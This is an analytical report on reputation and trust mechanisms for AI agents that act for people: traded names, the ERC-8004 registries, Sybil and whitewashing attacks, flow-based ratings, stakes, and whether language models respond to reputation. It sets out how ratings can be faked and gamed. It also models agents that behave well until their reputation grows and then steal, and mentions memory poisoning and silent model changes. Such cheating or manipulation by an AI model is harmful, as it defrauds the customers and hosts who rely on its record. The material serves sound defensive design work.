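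In *What's in a Name?*, Tadelis (1999) analyses a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers cannot see when the name changes owners. Names always find buyers, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. In *Observable Reputation Trading*, Hakenes and Peitz (2006) explain that this is because a good firm can earn a good name through its own work, whereas a bad firm can only buy one. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, yet better firms still cannot set themselves apart by buying better names. If hosts could not see who was running an agent under Maya's name, dishonest operators would have good reason to pay for that name.

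The result changes when customers can see the sale. Hakenes and Peitz use the example of German doctors, who sell their practices when they retire. Patients notice the change and learn from their first treatment whether the new doctor is good. Good doctors are willing to pay more for a good practice because they keep its most profitable patients, whom a bad doctor would soon lose. In the model's equilibrium, good doctors buy the good practices and patients are right to stay.

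A site could copy this by announcing when an agent has a new owner. But the mechanism depends on patients who come back, and a host may meet a particular guest only once. A dishonest buyer could defraud a series of strangers before the score fell. Renting is also harder to detect than a sale, because Maya's key still signs the delegation.

One argument for allowing sales is that someone who can sell her name has a reason to protect it until she leaves. Filipovich (2000) tested this in several model economies and found that trade in names did not improve what buyers received and could make it worse. In *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008), successful firms collect the full value of their reputation when they sell it, but earn a smaller premium for good work until then. In that model, trade in names typically reduces the number of new firms, and banning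 the trade raises welfare when entry is expensive. These are theoretical models of firms, but they count against any rule that lets a person pass on her record without remaining answerable for it. Full inheritance does worst on this point, and partial inheritance only lowers the price a copy would fetch.

An agent may also get a new owner. Suppose Maya transfers her agent, which inherited a tenth of her evidence and now has a score of 0.72. The inherited ratings describe Maya, so the site should remove them, leaving the agent's own five good and five bad jobs and a score of 0.50. The site can do this only if it stored the inherited and earned ratings separately, because it can't work them out from the 0.72 alone. Even the earned ratings may mislead if the new owner gives the agent different instructions or a different model. No general rule determines how much has to change before it counts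 as a new agent.

### People with nothing to pass on

Someone who joined the rental site yesterday has no ratings for an agent to inherit. The newcomer's agent starts at 0.50, while Maya's, which inherits a tenth of her evidence, starts at 0.90. The newcomer's agent would need eight good jobs in a row to reach 0.90, and 32 to match Maya's own 0.97. If hosts accept only agents above 0.90, it may never get those first eight jobs. Inheritance therefore extends established users' advantage to a new kind of work, even when their agents are no better than a newcomer's.

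Chishti and colleagues list some ways for new agents to start out: posting a higher stake, doing low-risk tasks in an isolated environment, or completing demonstration tasks. They leave the best balance between these to future experiments. A higher stake is easier for people with savings, and an agent can behave well in a demonstration and badly afterwards. The product's record with other customers could also help, because a newcomer may be using the same software as Maya, but a host would learn nothing from it about the newcomer as a guest.

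### What existing systems pass on

The working products pass on a person's status, not a record of her behavior. World's AgentKit passes on proof that the agent acts for a unique human. Para, which makes blockchain wallet software, passes on the result of an identity check like the one a bank does before opening an account.

Para's *Agent Identity* describes why a person's identity check doesn't carry over to their agent. A blockchain records the check against one address, and the agent has its own. A service that requires the check therefore finds no record for the agent and has no standard way to trace it to its owner. Para, which sells the product, says it creates the agent's wallet under the same user identity as the owner's, so that one check can serve in every application that uses Para. The status only shows whether the check was passed, so an agent that fails half its jobs has the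 same status as one that never fails.

Some plans go further and pass on reputation itself. *Identity Authentication Paradigm Designed for Agents*, part of a white paper from the blockchain project Origins Network, separates permissions into layers for the user, the agent and the session, so a thief who stole a session key could misuse only one operation. Reputation, however, would accumulate in a single scoring system across users, agents and services. The layers would limit how much money a compromised agent could lose, but not the damage to a score it shared with its owner. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for public agent registries, instead attaches feedback to the agent's own identifier.

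## Public records of agent reputation and how they are faked

ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping agents' ratings on a blockchain, where any site or agent can read them without a company's permission. It is meant to let agents that have never dealt with each other decide whether to do business. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and the contracts went live on Ethereum the following January. If Maya's agent registered there, it would start with an empty record instead of her 98 good ratings, and almost anyone could add to that record.

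### What the three registries hold

The standard defines three registries, each of them a smart contract with one copy per blockchain.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token. The token is a unique item on the blockchain that its owner can sell or give away, unlike the access tokens used for logins. Anyone can register an agent by paying the transaction fee. The owner, or an operator the owner appoints, then adds a link to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, and the addresses where other software can reach it. The owner can claim anything in this file. According to Ethereum's text of the specification, the registry can show that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

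Each review in the reputation registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's blockchain address, a numerical value, and up to two short tags that name what the value measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with more detail, including proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a review, which marks it as withdrawn but doesn't erase it. Anyone can attach a reply to a review, for instance to show that the customer got a refund.

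The rules on who may write a review loosened as the standard developed. In the first draft, both parties had to register, and the agent doing the work had to authorise its client to rate it. A later draft let unregistered clients write reviews but still required the agent's signed permission. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, in which anyone except an agent's owner and operators can rate it. The permission rule let an agent refuse reviews from customers who seemed likely to complain, and it didn't stop the agent from authorising its owner's other accounts. Dropping the rule solved the first problem but made it slightly easier for owners to review their own agents from other accounts.

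The validation registry records independent checks of agents' work. An agent's owner asks a particular validator to examine a job, and only that validator can record the result, a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic proof. Such checks would be much better evidence than a stranger's review, but Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the registry on the main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026.

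The standard leaves nearly all judgement to outside software. The reputation contract can average an agent's reviews, but whoever asks for the average has to supply a list of reviewers to include. Other developers have to work out which reviewers to believe, how to detect fake ones and how to punish dishonest validators. In *ERC-8004*, a forum thread about the draft, one participant explained that the draft does not require agents to put up a stake because a stake is not much use without a way to settle disputes, and any single scheme for both would suit only some kinds of work.

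### Selling an agent with its ratings

An agent's reviews are attached to its number, which the token's owner controls, so anyone who buys the token also gets the reviews. When the token is transferred, the contract clears the agent's payment address and the buyer has to prove control of a new one, but the reviews stay. *ERC-8004*, a page by RNWY, which sells an alternative, gives the example of an agent with 500 good reviews whose buyer benefits from all of them.

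In the economic models of traded names, the outcome depends heavily on whether customers can see the sale. Here they usually can, because the blockchain records the transfer, and a cautious site could ignore every review from before the latest transfer. But ERC-8217, another draft Ethereum standard, would make sales harder to spot by letting an owner tie an agent to a second "master" token. Selling the master token gives the buyer control of the agent without changing the agent's own ownership record, so a site that checked only that record would miss the sale.

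Another draft on Ethereum's site attaches trust to names in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory of readable names for blockchain addresses. A name's new owner inherits the trust others placed in the name, so the draft limits this risk by making statements of trust expire quickly.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a forum proposal, would block all transfers of agent tokens. RNWY leaves the original token unchanged and issues a second one that can't leave its first wallet, so selling the original separates the two. Neither method detects an owner selling the wallet's private key, because the tokens stay in the same wallet and the blockchain has no record of the sale.

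### Most registrations are placeholders

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Coinbase's Base network from launch until 13 May 2026. They also fetched the files that the records linked to and calculated each transaction's cost in dollars.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
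| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents had a valid file that listed at least one service, and the study did not establish that all of those services worked. The older empty registrations will probably stay empty. An owner might reasonably reserve a number before the agent is ready, but most owners who added a file later did so within a day. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but 85% of the agents there with a usable description had one of two stock descriptions, both about trading.

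Ownership was also concentrated. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this is innocent, because platforms register agents on behalf of their users. For example, one account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 agent tokens and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

### What a review is worth

Xiong and colleagues found neither proof of payment nor a reference to a task in 98.7% of reviews on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and 100% on BNB Smart Chain. One typical review gave agent 14645 on Ethereum a score of 80 on 30 January 2026, the day after the launch. Its comment, reproduced in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), praises the way "they've standardized agent interactions" and mentions no task or payment.

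Because reviewers might have paid without saying so, the study checked whether reviewers on Base had made any payment of the kind used by x402, the protocol for automatic payments. Only 6.2% had. The share who paid the agent they reviewed could be even lower, since some of these payments may have gone to other agents. Many agents share a wallet and many payments pass through a common escrow account, so the study could not reliably match payments to the agents under review. Some reviewers may have used a free service, but they left no evidence of it.

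The values are also hard to compare. The standard lets reviewers record ratings, yes-or-no answers, response times or income in dollars, and sets no common scale. On Base, 764 reviews had values above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures. On Ethereum, reviews tagged "review" mixed marks out of 5 with marks out of 100, so a 4 could be a high mark or a very low one. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores on one chain showed no significant correlation with scores on another.

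A simple average makes matters worse. Suppose an agent has n reviews with an average of m, and an attacker wants to move the average to t. A single review with this value is enough:

v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. The contract would accept a single review of about −155,000, which would bring that average down to zero.

If the contract allowed only values from 0 to 100, the attacker would need several reviews of 100 to raise a score. The number is

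k = n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

rounded up. An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 would need ten perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer reviews, and on all three blockchains the median agent would reach 90 with just one. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there had received $0.70 in payments that the study could attribute to it, or 259 times as much. These are tiny sums, and the study did not try to show that fake scores had caused anyone to lose money.

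Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median or trimmed average, which one extreme review can't distort. To control a median, an attacker would have to post about as many reviews as honest reviewers have. Posting that many for the agent with 1,552 reviews would cost about $4 at Base's prices, so a better formula doesn't help much while reviews are almost free.

### Tracing fake reviewers

An owner can get around the ban on rating her own agent by opening a new account, sending it a little money for fees, and writing the review from there. Xiong and colleagues used that first transfer to look for fake reviewers. They traced each reviewer's account to the one that first sent it money, then to that account's first funder, and so on. If account F first funded A and B, and A first funded C, then A, B and C belong to one group. They joined groups that spanned several blockchains and excluded smart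 contracts as funders, because unrelated people may use the same contract.

This method flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as taking part in a Sybil attack. A shared funder does not prove that accounts are working together, because two customers of the same exchange might receive their first coins from the same account, and a platform might pay its users' first fees. An attacker could also avoid detection by funding each account from a different source. The evidence is stronger for the largest groups, whose reviewers moved from agent to agent posting the same scores and tags.

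The researchers then removed every review by a flagged account, which left 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base with no reviews. Even if the method flagged some honest reviewers, a host checking the records on BNB Smart Chain or Base would have little reliable information. Among agents that kept some reviews, the removal lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged reviews were not always flattering.

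Xiong and colleagues advise limiting influence per principal instead of per address. The registry would group reviewers by shared funding or verified identity and limit how much each group could contribute. It would also extend the ban on rating your own agent to every account in the owner's group. Suppose an agent has ten honest reviews with a score of 60 each, and its owner posts 990 reviews with a score of 100 from 990 accounts. The average is 99.6. If the registry counts the owner's accounts as a single reviewer, the average drops to 63.6, and if it excludes them, the average is 60. But if the owner passes as 90 separate people, the average is 96.

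The limit therefore works only as well as the grouping does. Proof of personhood, which AgentKit uses, would be a more reliable basis for grouping than funding. Grouping by funding could be unfair to honest newcomers, because strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange might have to share one vote.

The researchers also want each review to refer to a real payment or task. This would help most if the reviewer had to pay someone else, because an owner with two accounts can pay her own agent, get the money back and lose only the fee.

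### Why cheap names hurt newcomers

Whitewashing, or registering an agent again to escape a bad score, costs little more than posting a fake review. ChaosChain's *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* puts the computing charge for registering an agent at about 1.2 times the charge for posting a review. At the review prices in the study, a new identity would cost roughly seven cents on Ethereum and a third of a cent on Base. Under the beta formula, an agent with five good jobs and eight bad ones has a score of 0.40, but its owner could register it again and start at 0.50.

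Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) models players who meet in random pairs and can each cooperate or cheat. If names are permanent, the others can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated. But a cheat who can freely change names can return as a newcomer, so no punishment can be worse than the treatment newcomers get. To deter cheating, established players have to treat newcomers badly enough that a cheat loses out by starting again.

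If someone can gain $600 by cheating a host, for example, starting again has to cost them at least $600, which could be through refused bookings, poorly paid first jobs or an entry fee. Honest newcomers have to bear this cost too, even if the threat of it deters all cheating. With a fee, at least someone receives the money, but it keeps out people who can't afford it.

Friedman and Resnick's alternative is to give each person one free name per community, with no replacement. An intermediary can issue these names without learning which name belongs to whom, and World's nullifiers serve a similar purpose. RNWY claims its non-transferable tokens do the same, but they only stop owners from selling a name. An owner with a bad record can open another wallet and get another token. RNWY also shows the age of each wallet, so newcomers again face suspicion.

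### Why no neutral formula can stop fake accounts

Whitewashing needs only one new name at a time, whereas in a Sybil attack someone creates many accounts at once. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman studied formulas that calculate scores from the links between accounts, such as who has rated or paid whom. A formula is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and gives no account special standing. It is nontrivial if it does not give everyone the same score. They proved that no symmetric, nontrivial formula can resist Sybil attacks.

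In the proof, an attacker copies the whole network. Suppose that Zoe has a higher score than Max in a network of 100 accounts. Max creates 100 fake accounts and links them to one another exactly as the real ones are linked, so one of the fakes has the same position in the copy as Zoe has in the original. However sophisticated the formula is, it depends only on the pattern of links, so it must give that fake, which Max controls, the same score as Zoe.

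The proof assumes that accounts and links are free, that each account counts separately, and that nobody has special standing. Each of the main remedies drops at least one of these assumptions.

| Remedy | Assumption it drops | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | Anyone can open any number of accounts | An issuer that can tell people apart |
| A stake for every agent | Accounts are free | Locked-up money and a fair way to judge misconduct |
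| A limit per principal | Each account counts separately | A reliable way to group accounts |
| Reviews only with payment | Links are free | Payments that don't return to the payer |
| Ratings from a chosen starting point | Nobody has special standing | An honest starting point |

A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread, who favours stakes, notes that ten thousand fake agents would then need ten thousand times the capital.

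### Maximum flow

The last remedy in the table calculates ratings from the point of view of a particular user. Suppose Maya wants to rate some agents she has never used. Each link in her network has a capacity, which is the amount that one party trusts another with:

- Maya trusts Ana with $50 and Ben with $30.
- Ana trusts an agent called Dora with $40.
- Ben trusts Dora with $10.
- Ben also trusts an account called Fake 1 with $20.

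Dora's rating is the largest amount that could flow from Maya to Dora without exceeding any link's capacity. At most $40 can go through Ana and $10 through Ben, so the rating is 50.

Fake 1 belongs to an attacker who has 1,000 accounts and has set them all to trust one another with $1 million. The only link from the honest users to these accounts is Ben's $20 link, so at most $20 can reach any of them. Their maximum rating is therefore 20, and adding another 100,000 fake accounts would not raise it. This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem, which states that the maximum flow between two points equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal would separate them.

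Max's copied network would get a rating of zero from Maya, because no link leads to it from anyone she trusts.

If Maya calculates each rating separately, all 1,000 fake accounts can have a rating of 20, because each calculation counts Ben's link in full. If she used these ratings as spending limits and paid every account $20, she would lose $20,000. The attacker's total is limited to $20 only if each payment uses up some of the link.

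### Anduin: ratings from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses flow to rate services from their payment history, without using reviews. The researchers worked at Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC. They collected records of 66 million x402 payments on 16 blockchains over 157 days, from March to August 2026. The payments totaled only $6.1 million, and the median was one cent.

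Anduin looks for short paths through the payment records. If Maya's agent has paid a weather service, and another buyer has paid both that service and a map service, a path leads from her agent to the map service. The amount paid sets the capacity of each link. Suppose her agent has paid the weather service $4, one other buyer has paid each service $8, and a second buyer has paid each service $1. The maximum flow from her agent to the map service is 4, because all of it has to pass through her agent's $4 link.

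Many services tie for first place under this rule, so Ramji and colleagues tested two looser versions. One calculates the flow through each of the other buyers separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. The other, which they judge the best, multiplies the capacity of the first link by the number of buyers who have paid both services, which gives 8.

To raise a fake map service's rating in any of the three versions, an attacker has to create buyers that pay the real weather service, and the attacker can't recover that money. Payments from the fake buyers to the attacker's own map service cost only the fees. Ramji and colleagues prove that the fake service's rating cannot exceed the amount the attacker has paid to the honest services that the victim already uses, however many fake buyers there are.

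They tested the ratings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established service for the first time. The preferred version put the service the buyer chose at the top of its list for up to 23.6% of them, even though the lists averaged 381 services. A ranking by popularity did so for 3.7%. Counting the buyers who had paid both services did nearly as well as the preferred version, at 23.2%, but was much easier to manipulate. Getting a fake service to the top of all 813 lists would cost $358 with this count and $8,259 with the preferred flow rating.

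The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Getting into the top five on every list would cost $1,661, or 4%. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and getting to the top of its list would cost $291. An attacker who then diverted 3% of that buyer's spending for another 90 days would make a profit.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the services that the victim already pays, which matters a great deal for the two looser versions. Suppose Maya's agent once paid $4 to a weather service that the attacker owns. The attacker could create 1,000 buyers, each paying $4 to that service and $4 to the fake map service. The attacker would get all of this money back, but would spend $34 on fees for the 2,000 payments, at the study's average of $0.017 each. The fake map service would then have a rating of 4,000 in both looser versions, but only 4 under strict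 maximum flow.

The proof also assumes that an attacker loses any money it pays to honest services, although the attacker might use or resell what it buys. The proof covers only fake services without genuine customers, so it does not apply to a service that behaves well for months before cheating.

More basically, a payment doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied. About half of the buyer-service pairs in the data had only one payment, which could mean that the buyer needed the service only once or had a bad experience. The test measured how well the ratings predicted buyers' choices, not whether those choices turned out well. It also covered only a small minority of buyers, since just 3,656 of 136,646 paid anyone in the following 30 days.

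### AgentValve: payments within the limits of trust

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses flow to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each payment uses up trust, which deals with the problem of calculating each rating separately.

Suppose Maya's agent tries to pay Fake 1 $20 in the network above. Software outside the blockchain finds a path from Maya through Ben. In one step, a smart contract checks that every link on the path has $20 of unused capacity, makes the payment and reserves that capacity. If her agent then tries to pay Fake 2, the contract rejects the payment because Ben's link to the attacker's accounts has no unused capacity left. The contract permanently removes the reserved capacity if the agent reports that Fake 1 cheated, and releases it for later payments if the report is positive or neutral.

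Maya does not get her $20 back. The design only ensures that the total amount honest users have at risk with dishonest accounts never exceeds the total capacity of the links leading to those accounts. The amount at risk stayed within that limit in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities on a network built from Ethereum transactions in 2026.

An attacker could also act as a buyer and file false reports against honest services to use up the trust between honest users. It first needs a link into the honest part of the network, which it can get only by paying honest services and reporting that they did well. Each false report also uses up some of that link. This limits the damage, but if paths can have at most five links, an attacker can still destroy up to $4 of trust between honest users for every $1 it has paid honest services.

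AgentValve depends on a set of accounts called TrustRoots, which everyone has to assume are honest and whose links start the network. It also depends on victims reporting a fraud before a deadline. A service that earns trust through good work can still cheat up to the amount of that trust.

Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21. That is trivial for Maya's $640 flat, but 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment in the Anduin data. For a large booking, the difficulty is finding enough trust, because Maya could pay the host $640 only if the paths between them had that much unused capacity.

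### What newcomers pay

As expected from Friedman and Resnick's model, both designs put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In Anduin, a buyer with no payment history can't get a rating for any service. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a list of approved services, which means relying on whoever draws up the list. Once the buyer has paid a service that other buyers also use, they can start to get ratings. A new service has no rating until some other buyer provides a path to it, so it has to find its first customers without Anduin's help.

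In AgentValve, a new service pays a fee to get its first link from a TrustRoot, and a new buyer can make a first payment through one. The fee must not be too low compared with the trust it buys. If $5 bought a link worth $20, a dishonest service could take $20 from its victims and make a $15 profit. But honest newcomers also have to pay a higher fee, before they have earned anything.

A network of this kind could also pass Maya's reputation to her agents. If other users trust her with $200 in total, she could give a new agent a link worth $50, and anyone with a path to her would then have a path to the agent. She could do this for ten agents, but because all of that trust would pass through her, together they could never draw on more than $200, as long as payments reserved capacity. An agent that cheated someone would use up trust that Maya and her other agents need.

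## Whether reputation can discipline an agent

Ratings discipline an agent only if whoever controls it would lose more by cheating than they would gain. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this choice for an agent that handles other people's money and can start again after stealing it.

### When cheating pays more today

In the model, an agent's reputation has two parts, each measured from 0 to 1. The level F is how well customers have rated the agent, and the maturity M is how much recent evidence supports that rating. An agent with perfect ratings from three customers has a high F but a low M. Together, F and M determine v, the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in each period. The other quantities are:

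- θ, the share of v that the agent could steal
- f, the fee an honest agent earns per unit of v
- κS, the stake the agent must deposit per unit of v
- a, the cost per period of tying up each unit of stake
- κR, the cost of getting back into business after cheating

An honest agent earns fv in fees and pays aκSv to keep its stake locked up. A cheat takes θv, forfeits κSv and pays κR. Cheating therefore pays more in the current period if

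(θv − κSv − κR) − (fv − aκSv) > 0

which rearranges to

[θ − f − κS(1 − a)]v − κR > 0.

Suppose a booking agent handles $1,000 of customers' money, so v = 1 in thousands of dollars. Let θ = 0.8, f = 0.05, κS = 0.3, a = 0.02 and κR = 0.05. A cheat takes $800, forfeits $300 and pays $50 to start again, which leaves $450. An honest agent earns $50 and pays $6 in holding costs, which leaves $44. Cheating therefore pays $406 more, which matches the value of about 0.41 on the left side of the formula.

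To remove this gain, the stake would have to exceed 0.7/0.98 of the money the agent handles, or about $714 per $1,000. The true figure is somewhat higher, because a cheat also saves the effort of doing the job well. The formula also assumes that a cheat always forfeits the stake. If only half of thefts led to forfeiture, the stake would have to exceed about $1,460 per $1,000, which is more than the agent handles.

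### Why a better reputation can make theft more tempting

This comparison ignores future income. An honest agent keeps its customers, while a cheat has to win new ones. Gatta and colleagues therefore compare the total value of honesty and cheating over time, multiplying income by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. The more often customers arrive, the closer β is to 1.

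They prove that a better or more mature reputation never lowers the total value of the agent's business, so reputation is an asset worth protecting. But a better reputation also brings in more money to steal, and either effect can outweigh the other.

In the simplest case, reputation changes very slowly, so an honest agent earns the same amount every period. In the example, that income is worth $44/(1 − β) in total. The table compares this total with the proceeds of theft, ignoring the small amount a cheat would earn under a new name.

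| | β = 0.90 | β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, handling $1,000 | $440 | $880 |
| Theft, handling $1,000 | $450 | $450 |
| Honesty, handling $2,000 | $880 | $1,760 |
| Theft, handling $2,000 | $950 | $950 |

When β is 0.90, doubling the agent's business raises the advantage of theft from $10 to $70. When β is 0.95, the same doubling raises the advantage of honesty from $430 to $810. In general, temptation grows with reputation if

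(θ − κS)(1 − β) − f + aκS

is positive, and shrinks if it is negative. With these numbers, the sign changes at a β of about 0.91.

At a β of 0.90, the agent would stay honest while it handled less than about $833 and steal once it handled more. Its record would be clean until then, so customers could not predict the theft from its ratings.

Gatta and colleagues also compare letting an agent that cheats keep its old name with a lower score and forcing it to start afresh. If the agent has a well-developed reputation, keeping the old name makes cheating more attractive, because much of the record survives. Under the beta formula, for example, an agent with 98 good ratings and 2 bad ones could steal once, receive one more bad rating and still score 0.96. In their simulations too, cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer situations when it forces a fresh start. A site would therefore do better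 to close a thief's account than to add one bad rating. However, the simulated newcomers start with almost no reputation, which is harsher than the beta formula's starting score of 0.50.

### What stakes cost honest agents

In the simulations, larger stakes generally made cheating profitable in fewer situations. But a cheat loses the stake once, while an honest agent bears the cost of holding it every period. If a = 0.075 and β = 0.95, each extra dollar of stake costs an honest agent 7.5 cents per period indefinitely, which is worth $1.50 today, more than the dollar a cheat would lose. A larger stake can therefore bring theft closer to being profitable for a busy agent. In the slow-changing case, Gatta and colleagues show that a larger stake never makes an honest agent steal as long as a is smaller than f. They leave for later work the case where stakes are too expensive for fees to cover.

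Stakes also reduce the quality of honest work. The cost of holding a stake makes extra business less profitable, so the agent has less reason to work to attract it. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the stake only just high enough to deter theft, and either paying interest on it or accepting assets with few other uses.

Lowering θ can achieve the same result more cheaply. Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, a customer pays into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether to release the money to the agent or refund it. If escrow cut θ from 0.8 to 0.1 in the example, the agent would have no immediate gain from theft even without a stake, but the customer would have to trust the evaluator.

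An agent or its owner could forfeit things other than money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests deposits of computing time, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) would let a system permanently bar an owner from deploying new agents. Both penalties require someone to decide whether misconduct occurred. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, but notes that these remedies work only as fast as people can act.

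### Whether language models respond to reputation

The economic model assumes that whoever chooses between honesty and theft considers their future income. An agent's owner may do this, but a language model that makes the choice itself might not.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly, but all would do better if they cooperated. It used six model set-ups, told each model to maximise its own points, and added different rules to the games. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that players achieved.

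| Rule added to the game | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with their past moves and those of their earlier partners | 23% |
| New partners each round, with their past moves only | 32% |
| The same partner every round | 59% |
| A mediator that can choose moves for the players | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to moves | 80% |

All of these rules can in theory sustain full cooperation, but the models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They acted selfishly 80% to 100% of the time towards partners who had just acted selfishly, yet cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In a further test on one of the games, a lower chance of another round was associated with more cooperation under the reputation rules, the opposite of what concern for future income would produce.

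Developers have since released newer models, and an agent working for a customer would not normally have instructions to maximise its own points. Still, the results suggest that enforceable payments, such as stakes, work better than ratings when the model itself makes the choice.

### The argument that agents cannot have a reputation

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than incentives. In their account, reputation helps others predict what someone will do and deters that person from misconduct. They argue that language-model agents have four features that prevent reputation from doing either.

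An agent consists of a model, instructions, tools, stored memory and the software that runs them. Its operator can replace any of these without changing the agent's name. An aircraft's tail number is useful because the airframe stays the same and engineers have to recertify modifications, but an agent can change without any outward sign.

The character a model presents depends on its instructions. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which assigning a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. Personas can also drift during ordinary conversations.

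An operator can normally delete anything an agent learns from a punishment. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so the lesson is only in the agent's working text or an external store. Hu and colleagues imagine telling an agent that it has been in jail. The agent might write a convincing apology, but it would lose the lesson if that text were deleted. Attackers can also insert false memories, and one attack that Hu and colleagues cite succeeded 98.2% of the time.

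Agents are easy to copy. An operator can run thousands of copies of an agent and delete any that acquire a bad record. A rival can also use a trusted agent's answers to imitate its model, then run the imitation under another name.

Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation needs, which fall into three groups.

| Purpose of reputation | Conditions it needs | Features that undermine them |
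|---|---|---|
| Identifying whom a record describes | A lasting identity; a high cost of getting a new one | Interchangeable parts, easy copying |
| Predicting conduct | Consistent behaviour; repeated dealings with the same agent; conduct that others can observe | Shifting personas, interchangeable parts |
| Correcting conduct | Memory of past dealings; fear of sanctions; other agents that learn from the punishment | Removable memory, easy copying |

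They conclude that ratings do active harm. An agent could earn a high score by completing many small jobs within hours, then cheat on a large one, where the score would reassure its victim. A score could also draw blame away from the operator, whom a regulator could hold responsible.

Rating an agent has been compared to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, who has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases. The comparison illustrates the argument but adds little evidence, since operators can keep an agent's configuration fixed.

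Fixed weights also help prediction, because a model that can't learn from punishment doesn't change with other experience either. Its past results should therefore be a reasonable guide to its future ones, as long as its configuration and tasks stay the same. People use breakdown records to choose cars in the same way, even though a bad record doesn't change how a car performs. In reply to a similar objection, Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary products are physically stable and their manufacturers are liable for defects, while neither is reliably true of agents. Their reply leaves room for a rating system that can establish that an agent is stable and that its maker is liable for defects.

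They also answer the objection that models are becoming safer. Better training may make an agent's persona more stable, but only for a particular configuration, and the operator can still replace the agent's components. Models that keep learning after release might remember sanctions, but their behaviour would then keep changing, so old ratings would predict it less well.

### Putting the principal's reputation at risk

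Corporations have reputations even though they have no bodies or feelings. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the people behind them, since shareholders can lose money, executives can be prosecuted and employees can lose their jobs. By the same reasoning, Maya's agent could have a reputation if Maya stood to lose from its misconduct.

This meets several of the eight conditions. Maya persists from one booking to the next, remembers penalties and wants to avoid them. Nobody can copy her, and other owners can learn from what happens to her. In Gatta and colleagues' formula, her involvement raises κR from the cost of setting up a new agent to the value of an account that took 100 stays to build. The benefit depends on the inheritance rule, because Maya risks nothing if her agent only gets a copy of her record.

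Hu and colleagues accept that holding the operator accountable works while someone identifiable runs the agent. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the start of the chain will be blamed for actions she barely understood or controlled. It fails completely if there is no such person, as when an owner abandons an agent that keeps running. The rental site could avoid abandoned agents by dealing only with agents that have an identifiable principal. Long chains of delegation are harder to handle, because the site could identify Maya and still punish her for a stranger's mistake.

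Her liability also does little to make the agent predictable. Fear of losing her account gives her a reason to choose software carefully and not to tell the agent to commit fraud. But if the supplier changes the model overnight, that fear doesn't affect how the agent handles the next booking. She might notice the change and switch products, but perhaps only after the agent has harmed a host.

### Models that change behind the same name

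Such changes can happen without notice. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed AI system behaves towards users, without a corresponding public disclosure. The model's weights need not change. A supplier might instead alter a safety filter or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same model name, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The supplier can point that name at updated versions, so using the same name does not guarantee getting the same model.

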